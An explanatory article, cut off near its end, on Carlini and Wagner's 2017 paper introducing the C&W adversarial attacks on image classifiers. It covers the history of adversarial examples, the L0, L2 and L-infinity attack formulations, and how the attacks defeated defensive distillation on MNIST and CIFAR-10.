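# Carlini and Wagner's "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" (IEEE S&amp;P 2017)

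## Adversarial examples and the defense that seemed to stop them, 2013 to 2016

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) is a paper by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, of the University of California, Berkeley, on how to test whether an image classifier can withstand attempts to fool it. Carlini and Wagner treated fooling a classifier as an optimization problem and built three attacks that way. The attacks beat earlier ones, often with changes to the image 2 to 10 times smaller. They also succeeded every time against defensive distillation, then a leading defense. Other researchers named them the C&W attacks and adopted them as a standard test for new defenses.

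### Fooling a classifier

A classifier, in this setting, is a neural network that takes in an image and picks one label from a fixed list. The image is a list of numbers $x$, one per pixel for a grey-scale picture and three per pixel for a color one, each between 0 (fully dark) and 1 (fully bright). Just before its last step the network computes one score per class. These scores are the logits, $Z(x)$, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function then turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

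$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. People read these as probabilities, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest probability.

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a good network mislabel an image by changing it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They called these altered images adversarial examples. In one demonstration, a network labeled a whole set of them "ostrich". Random noise is much less effective. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%, while random noise about sixteen times larger left roughly half the digits correctly labeled.

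An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific label that the attacker chose beforehand, which is harder. Carlini and Wagner mostly report targeted attacks, partly because every classifier makes some mistakes without being attacked. If a network already gets 20% of images wrong, an untargeted attack succeeds on those images without changing them.

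They also assume a white-box attacker, one who knows the network's architecture and all its parameters. Szegedy and colleagues had found that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, even one with a different design or different training data. In their MNIST tests, the share of examples that carried over ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks. Because of this transferability, an attacker with no access to a network can sometimes train a substitute and use adversarial examples made for it, so keeping the network secret is a poor defense.

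### Three ways to measure a small change

"Slightly" needs a number. Carlini and Wagner use three distances between the original image and the altered one:

- L0 distance is the number of pixels changed. A color pixel counts once, however many of its three values differ.
- L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change: square the change to each value, add the squares and take the square root.
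- L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one pixel value.

If a four-pixel grey-scale image changes from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.0) to (0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.0), the difference is (0, +0.1, −0.2, 0). Two pixels differ, so the L0 distance is 2. The L2 distance is √(0.01 + 0.04), about 0.22. The L-infinity distance is 0.2.

If the attacker instead brightens all four pixels of the original by 0.1, the L0 distance rises to 4, while the L2 distance falls to 0.2 and the L-infinity distance to 0.1. Which altered image is closer to the original depends on which distance is used, and a network that resists attacks measured by one distance may not resist those measured by another. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three matches human perception exactly. They argue that two images look alike when any one of these distances is small enough, so a defense must at least resist attacks under all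 three.

### Proofs, attacks and what each can establish

A network's robustness at a given image is the size of the smallest change to the image that makes the network mislabel it. This size is very hard to compute exactly for a deep network, so researchers look for upper and lower bounds on it.

One way to evaluate a network's robustness is to prove that no change to an input below a certain size can alter its label. If the proof covers every change of L2 length under 0.1, then 0.1 is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Such proofs are sound but hard to carry out, and in 2016 the attempts all relied on approximations. The other way is to attack the network. If an attack finds a change of length 0.5 that alters the label, then 0.5 is an upper bound on the same distance.

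Attacks are much easier to run than proofs, so nearly everyone used them. But a weak attack can give an upper bound that is far too high. If a change of 0.12 is enough to fool the network but the attack finds only one of 0.5, the network looks about four times as robust as it is. An attack that finds nothing gives no upper bound at all and shows only that this particular search failed.

### The attacks available in 2016

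Szegedy and colleagues found their examples with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimization routine. For a chosen wrong label $l$, it looks for an image $x'$ that minimizes

$$c \cdot \lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{loss}(x', l)$$

where the loss is small when the network favors $l$ and the constant $c$ sets how much closeness counts. The attack solves this again and again with different values of $c$, keeping the closest image that works, which makes it slow.

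Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered something far cheaper. Their fast gradient sign method computes once, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would increase the network's error, and then moves all the pixels by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathrm{loss}(x, y))$$

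Here $y$ is the correct label. They argued that such a crude step works because networks behave in a largely linear way, so thousands of tiny changes, all in the harmful direction, add up to a large shift in the output. With ε at 0.25, a simple MNIST classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced the iterative form in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. It takes many small steps instead of one large one, and after each step clips every pixel to within ε of its original value. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it altered the images more subtly than the single step did, and many of the altered images still fooled the classifier after the team printed them and photographed the printouts with a phone.

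Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) describe the saliency-map attack, or JSMA, in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. It uses the L0 distance, which counts the pixels changed. The attack computes how strongly each pixel affects each class, picks the pair of pixels that most helps the target class at the expense of the others, sets both to an extreme value, and repeats. On MNIST it reached its target in 97.10% of attempts and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average.

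DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), is an untargeted attack that aims for a small L2 distance. It treats the boundaries between classes as flat near the current image, takes the shortest step to the nearest boundary, and repeats from there until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already warned that imprecise attacks could give misleading conclusions about robustness. Judging by the fast gradient sign method, fooling one MNIST network took a change as large as the image itself, but DeepFool needed only a fifth of that.

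All of these attacks date from 2013 or later, but the subject is older. A reader of Carlini and Wagner's paper could easily think otherwise, which Carlini (2022) calls a mistake in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, where he says he had not read the older work. One example is *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; online copy 2017), which used gradients to evade several widely used kinds of classifier, including support vector machines and neural networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field back more than a decade, to studies of the security of simpler learning algorithms. Carlini doubts that the older papers would have changed the attacks much, since the problems were different enough to need new methods. Still, the paper that introduced defensive distillation, the defense he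 and Wagner set out to break, cites the 2013 study.

### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to shrink networks. An engineer trains a large network, records the class probabilities it outputs for each training image, and trains a smaller network to reproduce them. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues kept the procedure but gave both networks the same architecture, because they wanted to make the second network resistant to attack.

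The method depends on a constant called the temperature, $T$, which divides the logits before the softmax:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

An ordinary softmax has $T = 1$. At $T = 10$, the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 in place of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The higher the temperature, the more even the probabilities. Defensive distillation then has four steps:

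1. Train a first network, the teacher, in the usual way but with the softmax at a high temperature $T$.
2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at temperature $T$, and keep its probabilities as "soft labels".
3. Train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, again at temperature $T$.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues gave two main reasons why defensive distillation should help against adversarial examples. The first was that soft labels carry more information than ordinary ones. An ordinary label marks a badly written 7 as a 7 and nothing else, which pushes the network toward overconfidence. A soft label might give 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "1", reflecting the resemblance between the two digits. They expected a network trained on soft labels to fit its training images less tightly and to behave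 more sensibly on images near them.

Their second reason concerns gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes. Attacks use them to decide how to alter an image. Papernot and colleagues derived a formula showing that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes all these gradients smaller, so the network should respond less to small changes. However, step 4 removes the high temperature before anyone uses the network. They believed that training would have stored the lower sensitivity in the weights, but added that "further formal analysis is needed".

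The measurements looked excellent. For each network, they took 100 test images and tried to get the network to classify each one as each of the nine wrong classes, 900 attempts in total. They used their own saliency-map attack and stopped each attempt once it had changed 112 input values. They did this on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes.

| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
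|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The fall "from 95% to 0.5%" that Carlini and Wagner quote comes from the MNIST column. The defense reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1.37%. It shrank gradients by factors of up to 10³⁰ and raised the average share of pixels that the attack had to change on MNIST from 1.55% to 14.08%.

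The last figure, an average of 14.08%, may reflect the search's cutoff more than the distance to the nearest adversarial example, because the cap of 112 pixels is 14.3% of an MNIST image. The gradients raise a similar doubt, since an attack that relies on them can fail when they vanish, even if an adversarial example is close by. All the results in the table come from a single attack, and its failures don't show that another attack would also fail.

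Papernot and colleagues acknowledged part of this, writing that L-BFGS, the fast gradient sign method or other techniques might still get through, though they thought distillation would likely help there too. Papernot and McDaniel's follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016), reports that the defense also makes the fast gradient sign method less effective. They were more confident about attackers who know of the defense than the evidence allowed. They argued that defensive distillation would not start an arms race, because existing attacks were already close to optimal for any network and it was not clear how an attacker could adapt. Carlini and Wagner disputed this the same month in a short note, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), which adapted the saliency-map attack to distilled networks. Their full paper followed within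 weeks.

### The paper's way into print

Carlini and Wagner posted *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* on the preprint server arXiv in August 2016. According to Carlini, they had modest hopes for it because the attack was so simple, and they planned to send it to a workshop called AISec. When the workshop moved its deadline back, they noticed that the deadline for Euro S&P, a more respected security conference, was only days later, and submitted the paper there.

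The conference rejected the paper. One early reviewer wrote only a single sentence, saying that this was not a security paper and belonged at a machine learning venue, an odd objection given that Euro S&P had published the saliency-map attack that same year. Another found the paper uninteresting. A rebuttal changed little. A few of the final reviewers liked the work, but the majority thought it had "no real insights" and "limited novelty", and lacked a clear motivation for studying the security of machine learning.

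The August version of the paper compared the new attacks with L-BFGS, the fast gradient sign method and JSMA, and tested them against defensive distillation only on MNIST. The later version added DeepFool and the iterative sign method to the comparison and also tested distillation on CIFAR-10. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had published the defensive distillation paper in 2016, accepted it for its meeting in San Jose on May 22 to 26, 2017. It appears on pages 39 to 57 of the proceedings (Carlini and Wagner, 2017).

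## How the three attacks work

Carlini and Wagner start from the problem that every targeted attack tries to solve. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $t$, find the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the network output $t$ and still leaves a valid image:

$$\text{minimize } D(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{such that } C(x+\delta) = t \text{ and } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

$D$ is one of the three distances, $C$ gives the label that the network outputs, and $n$ is the number of values in the image. Carlini and Wagner wanted to solve this problem with gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. Gradient descent changes the image in many small steps, each in the direction that most reduces some quantity. The label can't be that quantity, because it stays the same under almost every small change and then switches all at once.

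### Turning the label into a penalty

The way around this is a function $f$ that measures how far the network is from outputting $t$. It should be zero or negative when the network outputs $t$ and positive otherwise. In the slides for their 2017 talk, Carlini and Wagner illustrated the idea with 1 minus the probability of $t$. The penalty is 1 when the network gives $t$ no probability, and it shrinks to 0 as that probability rises to 1. The attack then minimizes a single sum:

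$$D(x, x+\delta) + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

The constant $c$ sets the weight of the misclassification term $f$ relative to the distance. If $c$ is too small, the unchanged image gives the lowest sum and the attack fails. If $c$ is too large, the first steps of gradient descent reduce $f$ without limiting the distance, and the attack changes the image more than necessary. In a test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. With $c$ above 1, it always succeeded but made larger changes.

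The right value of $c$ differs from image to image, so the attack uses binary search to look for the smallest $c$ that works, lowering it after a success and raising it after a failure. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest working $c$ gave a distance within 5% of the best one in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

### Keeping pixels between 0 and 1

The L-BFGS routine can hold each pixel value between 0 and 1 by itself, but most optimizers can't. Carlini and Wagner tried three ways of adding the limit:

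- Projected gradient descent takes a step and then clips any value outside the range back to 0 or 1. (A later attack, PGD, has the same name.) This can go wrong with optimizers that build each step partly on earlier ones, since the clipping changes the image between steps.
- Clipped gradient descent lets the stored values leave the range and clips only what goes into the network. If a stored value reaches 1.3, the network receives 1.0, and lowering the stored value to 1.29 makes no difference. The gradient there is zero, so the value can get stuck.
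- A change of variables replaces each pixel value by a formula that cannot leave the range. The attack searches over a new number $w_i$, which may take any value, and sets the pixel to

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i) + 1)$$

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the formula's result lies between 0 and 1. A pixel value of 0.9 corresponds to $w$ = 1.10. Raising $w$ by 1 brings the pixel to 0.985, and raising it by another 1 brings it to 0.998. Lowering $w$ by 1 from 1.10 gives 0.55. A pixel of exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite $w$, so Carlini and Wagner stretch the formula's range slightly.

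Because the limit is built in, any optimizer works. Carlini and Wagner tried three, and all gave equally good results, but Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts its own step sizes, was the fastest.

### Seven candidates for the penalty

Many functions could serve as $f$, and the final version of the paper lists seven. Write $F_t$ and $Z_t$ for the target's probability and logit, and $F_o$ and $Z_o$ for the highest probability and the highest logit among the other classes. In this shorter notation, the printed formulas are:

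| Loss | Formula |
|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $1 - \mathrm{loss}_t$ |
| $f_2$ | $(F_o - F_t)^+$ |
| $f_3$ | $\mathrm{softplus}(F_o - F_t) - \log 2$ |
| $f_4$ | $(0.5 - F_t)^+$ |
| $f_5$ | $-\log(2F_t - 2)$ |
| $f_6$ | $(Z_o - Z_t)^+$ |
| $f_7$ | $\mathrm{softplus}(Z_o - Z_t) - \log 2$ |

The notation $(x)^+$ means $\max(x, 0)$, and softplus is a smooth version of it. The loss in $f_1$ is cross-entropy, $-\log F_t$, the usual loss for training classifiers. The functions $f_2$ and $f_6$ have the same form, but $f_2$ uses probabilities and $f_6$ uses logits.

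Carlini and Wagner tested every combination of loss function and method for keeping pixels valid on 1,000 random cases. Each run used 20 rounds of binary search, with 10,000 steps of Adam per round. The table gives the mean L2 distance on MNIST for a random wrong target class, with the success rate in brackets.

| Loss | Change of variables | Clipped | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$, cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
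| $f_2$, on probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| $f_6$, on logits | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |

The mean distances cover only successful attacks, so they are meaningful only alongside the success rates. With the change of variables, $f_2$ has a lower mean than $f_6$, but it fails in more than half of the cases, presumably the harder ones. When the target is the hardest class for each image, the mean for $f_2$ falls further, to 2.93, because it succeeds only 18% of the time. The loss on logits, $f_6$, still succeeds every time, with a mean of 6.03.

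The paper's table doesn't support its claim that cross-entropy is the worst of the seven objective functions. Cross-entropy needed changes about 25% larger than $f_6$ did, but it never failed, while $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$ failed on roughly half of the random targets. The claim dates from the August version, which tested untargeted attacks. In those tests, cross-entropy did have the largest mean distance, 2.03 against 1.11 for $f_6$.

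The choice of method for keeping pixels in the valid range mattered much less. With $f_6$, the change of variables used in the final attack did no better than simple projection.

### Why one constant suits the logits

The single $c$ in the sum stays fixed during a run. That works only if $f$ responds about as strongly at the start of the search as at the end. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rises almost linearly along a straight line from the original image to the adversarial example. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and then steep.

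A calculation with two classes shows the effect. Suppose the correct class starts 14 ahead of the target in logits, and the attack cuts that lead by 1. Later it cuts the last 1. The penalties fall by these amounts:

| Penalty | Lead falls from 14 to 13 | Lead falls from 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| $f_6$, on logits | 1 | 1 |
| $f_2$, on probabilities | 0.000003 | 0.46 |
| Log-probability of the correct label (untargeted $f_1$, August version) | 0.000001 | 0.38 |
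| Cross-entropy toward the target, $-\log F_t$ | 1.00 | 0.62 |

$c$ has to be enormous for $f_2$ to move the image at all. Once the image has moved a little, the same $c$ is so large that the distance has almost no effect on gradient descent. Carlini and Wagner found that $f_4$, another loss on probabilities, needed an average $c$ of about a million.

They give the same explanation for $f_1$. It fits the August version, where $f_1$ lowered the probability of the correct label, but it doesn't fit a targeted attack with ordinary cross-entropy, as the last row shows. The August version also points out that cross-entropy keeps rewarding the attack for moving farther after the label has changed, whereas $f_6$ stops decreasing at 0.

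### Two wrong formulas

In his 2022 reflection, Carlini writes that two of the printed equations are wrong, but that rescaling by a constant would fix them. He doesn't say which two, but they can be identified by plugging in numbers.

The first is $f_1$, which has the wrong sign. If the network is certain of the target, $F_t$ = 1, the cross-entropy is 0 and $f_1$ is 1, a positive value that signals failure. At $F_t$ = 0.1, the cross-entropy is 2.3 and $f_1$ is −1.3, which signals success. The formula was right for the untargeted attack in the August version, where the loss referred to the correct label, but it needed a change of sign when the target replaced that label.

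The second is $f_5$. Since $F_t$ is at most 1, $2F_t - 2$ is never positive, so it has no real logarithm. At $F_t$ = 0.5, for instance, the formula takes the logarithm of −1. Replacing the formula with $-\log(2F_t)$ gives 0 at a probability of 0.5 and a negative number above that, as intended.

The corrections also cast doubt on the comparison. Both corrected formulas are cross-entropy plus a constant, which has no effect on gradients, so they should lead to the same adversarial examples. Yet the published means differ, 4.35 for $f_1$ and 3.58 for $f_5$, so at least one row must come from some other formula. Carlini wonders whether other losses won because of these mistakes. If the $f_5$ row is the correct one, cross-entropy came within about 3% of $f_6$. A later comparison on ImageNet, *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020), found that cross-entropy optimizes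 faster. There is a strong case for using logits instead of probabilities, but only a weak one for preferring them to cross-entropy on an ordinary network.

### The L2 attack

The L2 attack puts the pieces together. It searches for the $w$ that minimizes

$$\left\lVert \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x \right\rVert_2^2 + c \cdot f\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\right)$$

with a slightly modified $f_6$:

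$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The new parameter κ (kappa) sets how confidently the network must choose the target class. Suppose three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, and the second is the target. The highest other logit is 2, so $f$ = 2 − 1 = 1. If the attack changes the image until the logits are 1.4, 1.6 and 0.1, the target leads by 0.2. With κ = 0, $f$ is now 0, and a larger lead would not lower it further. With κ = 5, $f$ is −0.2 and can keep falling until the target leads by 5. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 in their main tests. Higher values produce examples that transfer better to other networks.

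Gradient descent can settle on a solution that is better than any nearby but not the best overall. To make this less likely, the attack can also start from several random points around the original image, no farther from it than the closest adversarial example found so far.

The search uses continuous pixel values, but image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attack has to round its result. Earlier attacks could mostly ignore rounding, since a change of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale is about 25 levels, but some of the new changes are only a level or two. If rounding makes the attack fail, a further search changes one pixel value at a time to repair it, which worked in every case.

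### The L0 attack

The L0 distance counts changed pixels, so changing a pixel by 0.01 costs as much as changing it by 0.9. Making a change slightly smaller doesn't lower the count, and gradient descent has no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner use the L2 attack to eliminate pixels instead:

1. Let the L2 attack change any pixel, and find an adversarial example.
2. For each pixel, multiply the size of its change by the gradient of $f$ at that pixel. This estimates how much the change contributed.
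3. Return the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and freeze it there.
4. Run the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels, and repeat until it fails. The last success is the answer.

A large change to a pixel can contribute little. A pixel that changes by 0.5 with a gradient of size 0.1 contributes 0.05, while one that changes by only 0.1 with a gradient of size 2 contributes 0.2, so the attack freezes the first. When Carlini and Wagner instead froze the pixel with the smallest change, the final examples had 1.5 times as many altered pixels.

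JSMA works in the opposite direction, starting with no pixels and adding them. Neither method guarantees the smallest possible set. The elimination stops when the L2 attack can't reduce the set further this way, though a different, smaller set may exist.

Each round needs a suitable $c$, so the attack starts with a very low value and doubles it until the L2 attack succeeds. Each round also starts from the previous solution, which saves many steps. The released code, *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), is faster still because it freezes several low-impact pixels per round. It also multiplies the absolute values of each pixel's change and gradient. The printed formula omits the absolute values, and taken literally it would pick the most useful pixel to freeze, because a helpful change and its gradient have opposite signs.

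### The L-infinity attack

The L-infinity distance depends only on the largest change to any pixel. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. Gradient descent on this distance reduces the first change but doesn't limit the second, which may then grow past it. The next step reduces the second change and leaves the first free to grow. The search can go back and forth without making progress.

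Carlini and Wagner therefore penalize every change above a threshold τ (tau):

$$\text{minimize } c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i (\delta_i - \tau)^+$$

The threshold τ starts at 1. If every change ends up below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and runs again from the previous solution. It stops when some change stays above τ. Reducing τ from 1 to 0.17, about the average result on MNIST, takes 17 reductions. The attack raises $c$ by doubling it, as the L0 attack does.

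As printed, the penalty leaves out pixels that become darker. With τ at 0.2 and changes of 0.30, −0.25 and 0.05, the formula gives 0.10 because it excludes the second pixel. With absolute values it gives 0.15. Hyperion, a machine learning toolkit with its own version of the attack, uses the absolute value.

### Results on undefended networks

Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with earlier ones on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, and on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Google's Inception v3 network had labeled correctly. An attack succeeds if the network gives the altered image the target label, however large the change. The table gives mean distances for random targets, with success rates below 100% in brackets. JSMA has two forms, one using logits (Z) and one using probabilities (F).

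| Distance | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | C&W | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| L0 | JSMA-Z | 56 | 58 | (0%) |
| L0 | JSMA-F | 45 | 110 | (0%) |
| L2 | C&W | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| L-infinity | C&W | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L-infinity | Fast gradient sign | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| L-infinity | Iterative gradient sign | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |

The L0 attack changed about a third as many pixels as the better form of JSMA on MNIST, and less than a quarter as many on CIFAR-10. JSMA could not run on ImageNet because searching every pair of values would take about 2³⁶ operations per step. The L0 attack needed to change 410 pixels on ImageNet, under half a percent of the image.

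DeepFool has no targeted form, so its L2 results are fairly compared with the new attack's results on the easiest target class. The new attack needed a mean distance of 1.36 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.11 and 0.85 for DeepFool. Across all the L0 and L2 results, the new attacks improve on the best earlier attack by a factor of about 1.6 to 6, somewhat less than the "2 to 10 times" in the paper's summary.

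The new L-infinity attack improves only slightly on the iterative sign method for MNIST and CIFAR-10. For the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, the older method did better, with an average distortion of 0.0078 against 0.0092. The new attack had a clear lead only on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner write that they could give an ImageNet photograph any label by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel value. One brightness level is about 0.004, which matches their average for untargeted attacks, but a random target took about one and a half levels on average, and the least likely label about two and a half.

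Most of the MNIST digits altered by the L2 attack look the same as the originals, while the L0 attack's changes are noticeable. Carlini and Wagner also started from an all-black image and searched for the smallest change that would make the network classify it as each digit. JSMA had produced recognizable shapes for some digits in an earlier test of this kind, but none of the new images looked like digits.

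### Running time

This precision makes the attacks slow. With 20 values of $c$ and 10,000 steps for each, a full L2 attack takes up to 200,000 steps from each starting point. Carlini and Wagner report that the L2 and L-infinity attacks were usually 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and the L0 attack 2 to 10 times slower than their own sped-up JSMA. They give no exact times because the implementations weren't comparable. For example, only their L2 code ran hundreds of attacks at once on a graphics processor. No attack took more than a few minutes per image, which wouldn't stop a real attacker but adds up for a researcher testing thousands of images.

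Carlini now thinks the attack was too complicated. He says that Adam, the long runs, the binary search and the tanh formula each improved the results by roughly 5%, and that plain gradient descent would have worked well enough. Torchattacks, a library of ready-made attacks, has a simpler version that omits the binary search because the search takes too long, and by default runs 50 steps with $c$ fixed at 1. This version is a much weaker test of a network than the attack in the paper.

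## How the attacks broke defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner first broke defensive distillation in a July 2016 note, using a repaired version of JSMA, the attack that Papernot and colleagues had used to test the defense. They divided the logits by the distillation temperature $T$ before computing the gradients of the class probabilities. They also changed how JSMA scores a pixel, subtracting its effect on the other classes from its effect on the target instead of multiplying the two. These changes let them search single pixels instead of every pair, which reduced the computation per step by a factor of 768 with no loss of accuracy.

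Carlini and Wagner ran the repaired attack on an MNIST network distilled at $T$ = 100, where the original attack had succeeded in only 0.45% of attempts. The repaired attack succeeded in 96.4% of attempts and changed 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7% of the image, while the original test had allowed up to 112 pixels. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. The distilled network was therefore slightly easier to fool, although Carlini and Wagner note that the comparison isn't entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

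The note covers one attack, modified specifically for distillation, on one dataset and under one distance metric. In the 2017 paper, Carlini and Wagner broke distillation with general-purpose attacks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, under all three distance metrics. They also tried to explain why each older attack had failed.

### Why the gradients vanished

During training at $T$ = 100, the softmax receives the logits divided by 100. To produce the right probabilities, the network has to learn logits about 100 times larger than usual. Carlini and Wagner checked this by adding up the absolute values of the logits for each image (the L1 norm). The mean was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one, 83 times as large.

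Attacking the network becomes difficult when the temperature is set back to 1 but the logits stay large. With two classes, for example, the correct class's logit might be 8 higher than the other's in an ordinary network and 800 higher in the distilled one.

| Network | Logit gap | Temperature | Probability of the other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 1 | 0.000335 |
| Distilled, in training | 800 | 100 | 0.000335 |
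| Distilled, in use | 800 | 1 | 4 × 10⁻³⁴⁸ |

If the other class has probability $p$, then $p$ changes with the logit gap at a rate of $p(1-p)$. In the ordinary network this rate is about 0.0003, which is small but usable. In the distilled network it is about 10⁻³⁴⁷, which the computer stores as zero because the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The gradient at each pixel is this rate multiplied by the pixel's effect on the gap, so it is also zero, and an attack that follows the gradient of the probabilities has no direction to move in.

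Carlini and Wagner give this as the reason L-BFGS, DeepFool and the version of JSMA that uses probabilities all fail. Papernot and colleagues had used that version on distilled networks, as they told Carlini and Wagner privately.

The vanishing gradient doesn't make the network harder to fool. The label depends only on which logit is largest, and dividing all the logits by 100 leaves their order unchanged. The distilled network therefore gives every image the same label at $T = 1$ as at $T = 100$, and the nearest adversarial example is equally far away at both. L-BFGS works again if the attacker divides the logits by $T$ or switches to a loss on the logits.

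Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, found that defensive distillation doesn't need its teacher network. They trained a single network at a high temperature and then set the temperature to 1. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the network was as accurate and as resistant to attack as one trained with full defensive distillation. Papernot and colleagues had credited the soft labels with part of the benefit, but this result suggests that the benefit comes from the change of temperature alone.

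### Why JSMA also failed on logits

The original JSMA also fails on distilled networks, even though it uses logits and so its gradients don't vanish. It accepts a change only if the change raises the target's logit and lowers the sum of all the other logits. Every class counts equally in that sum, even one the network has no chance of predicting.

Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10, the target class 0 and a third class −100. Changing a certain pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the third class's by 15. The target's logit would then equal the correct class's, while the third class, at −85, would still have practically no probability. JSMA rejects the pixel because changing it would increase the sum of the non-target logits.

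The loss $f_6$, which subtracts the target's logit from the highest of the others, falls from 10 to 0 in this example. It does not depend on the third class here, and because it does not use the softmax, it also avoids the vanishing gradient. Larger logits make $f_6$ larger, but the attack's binary search can offset this with a smaller $c$.

Carlini and Wagner write that distillation magnifies JSMA's weakness by making the logits $T$ times larger. This can't be the whole explanation, because if distillation multiplied every logit by exactly $T$, JSMA would rank the pixels in the same order and make the same changes. Distillation must also change the logits of unlikely classes relative to the rest, but Carlini and Wagner report only the average size of the logits, which can't show such a change.

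### Results on distilled networks

All three C&W attacks produced the target class every time on networks distilled at $T$ = 100. The table compares the mean distances for random targets on distilled and ordinary networks.

| Distance | Dataset | Ordinary | Distilled | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | MNIST | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| L0 | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 | 15% |
| L2 | MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
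| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| L-infinity | MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| L-infinity | CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "has added almost no value". They report that the L0 and L2 attacks do slightly worse against it and the L-infinity attack does about equally well. The MNIST figures roughly fit that description, but on CIFAR-10 the L2 and L-infinity distances nearly doubled, and for the easiest targets the L2 distance more than doubled, from 0.17 to 0.36.

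The August 2016 version, which tested only MNIST, was more favorable to distillation. It reported that distances increased by about 20% for L2, 40% for L0 and more than 100% for L-infinity, and said distillation had added "at least some security". The later version reported an L-infinity increase of 13% on MNIST, so comparing one pair of networks may not reveal much about distillation in general.

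Even so, the defense does not produce the steep fall in attack success that Papernot and colleagues had reported. It only makes an attacker change each pixel by about six brightness levels out of 255 (a change of 0.023), compared with three for the ordinary network, and both changes are hard to notice.

Carlini and Wagner also repeated Papernot and colleagues' temperature experiment on MNIST, training networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. Higher temperatures again made JSMA fail more often, but they did not move the adversarial examples farther away. With the L2 attack, the mean distance to an adversarial example had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). The experiment doesn't cover CIFAR-10, where distillation had the larger effect.

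### A second break, by transfer

An attacker can also avoid using the distilled network's gradients by making adversarial examples on an ordinary network and trying them on the distilled one. With κ = 0, the L2 attack's examples lie at the boundary of the network they were made for, so a second network with a slightly different boundary may still label them correctly. Raising κ to 40 pushes the examples well past the first network's boundary.

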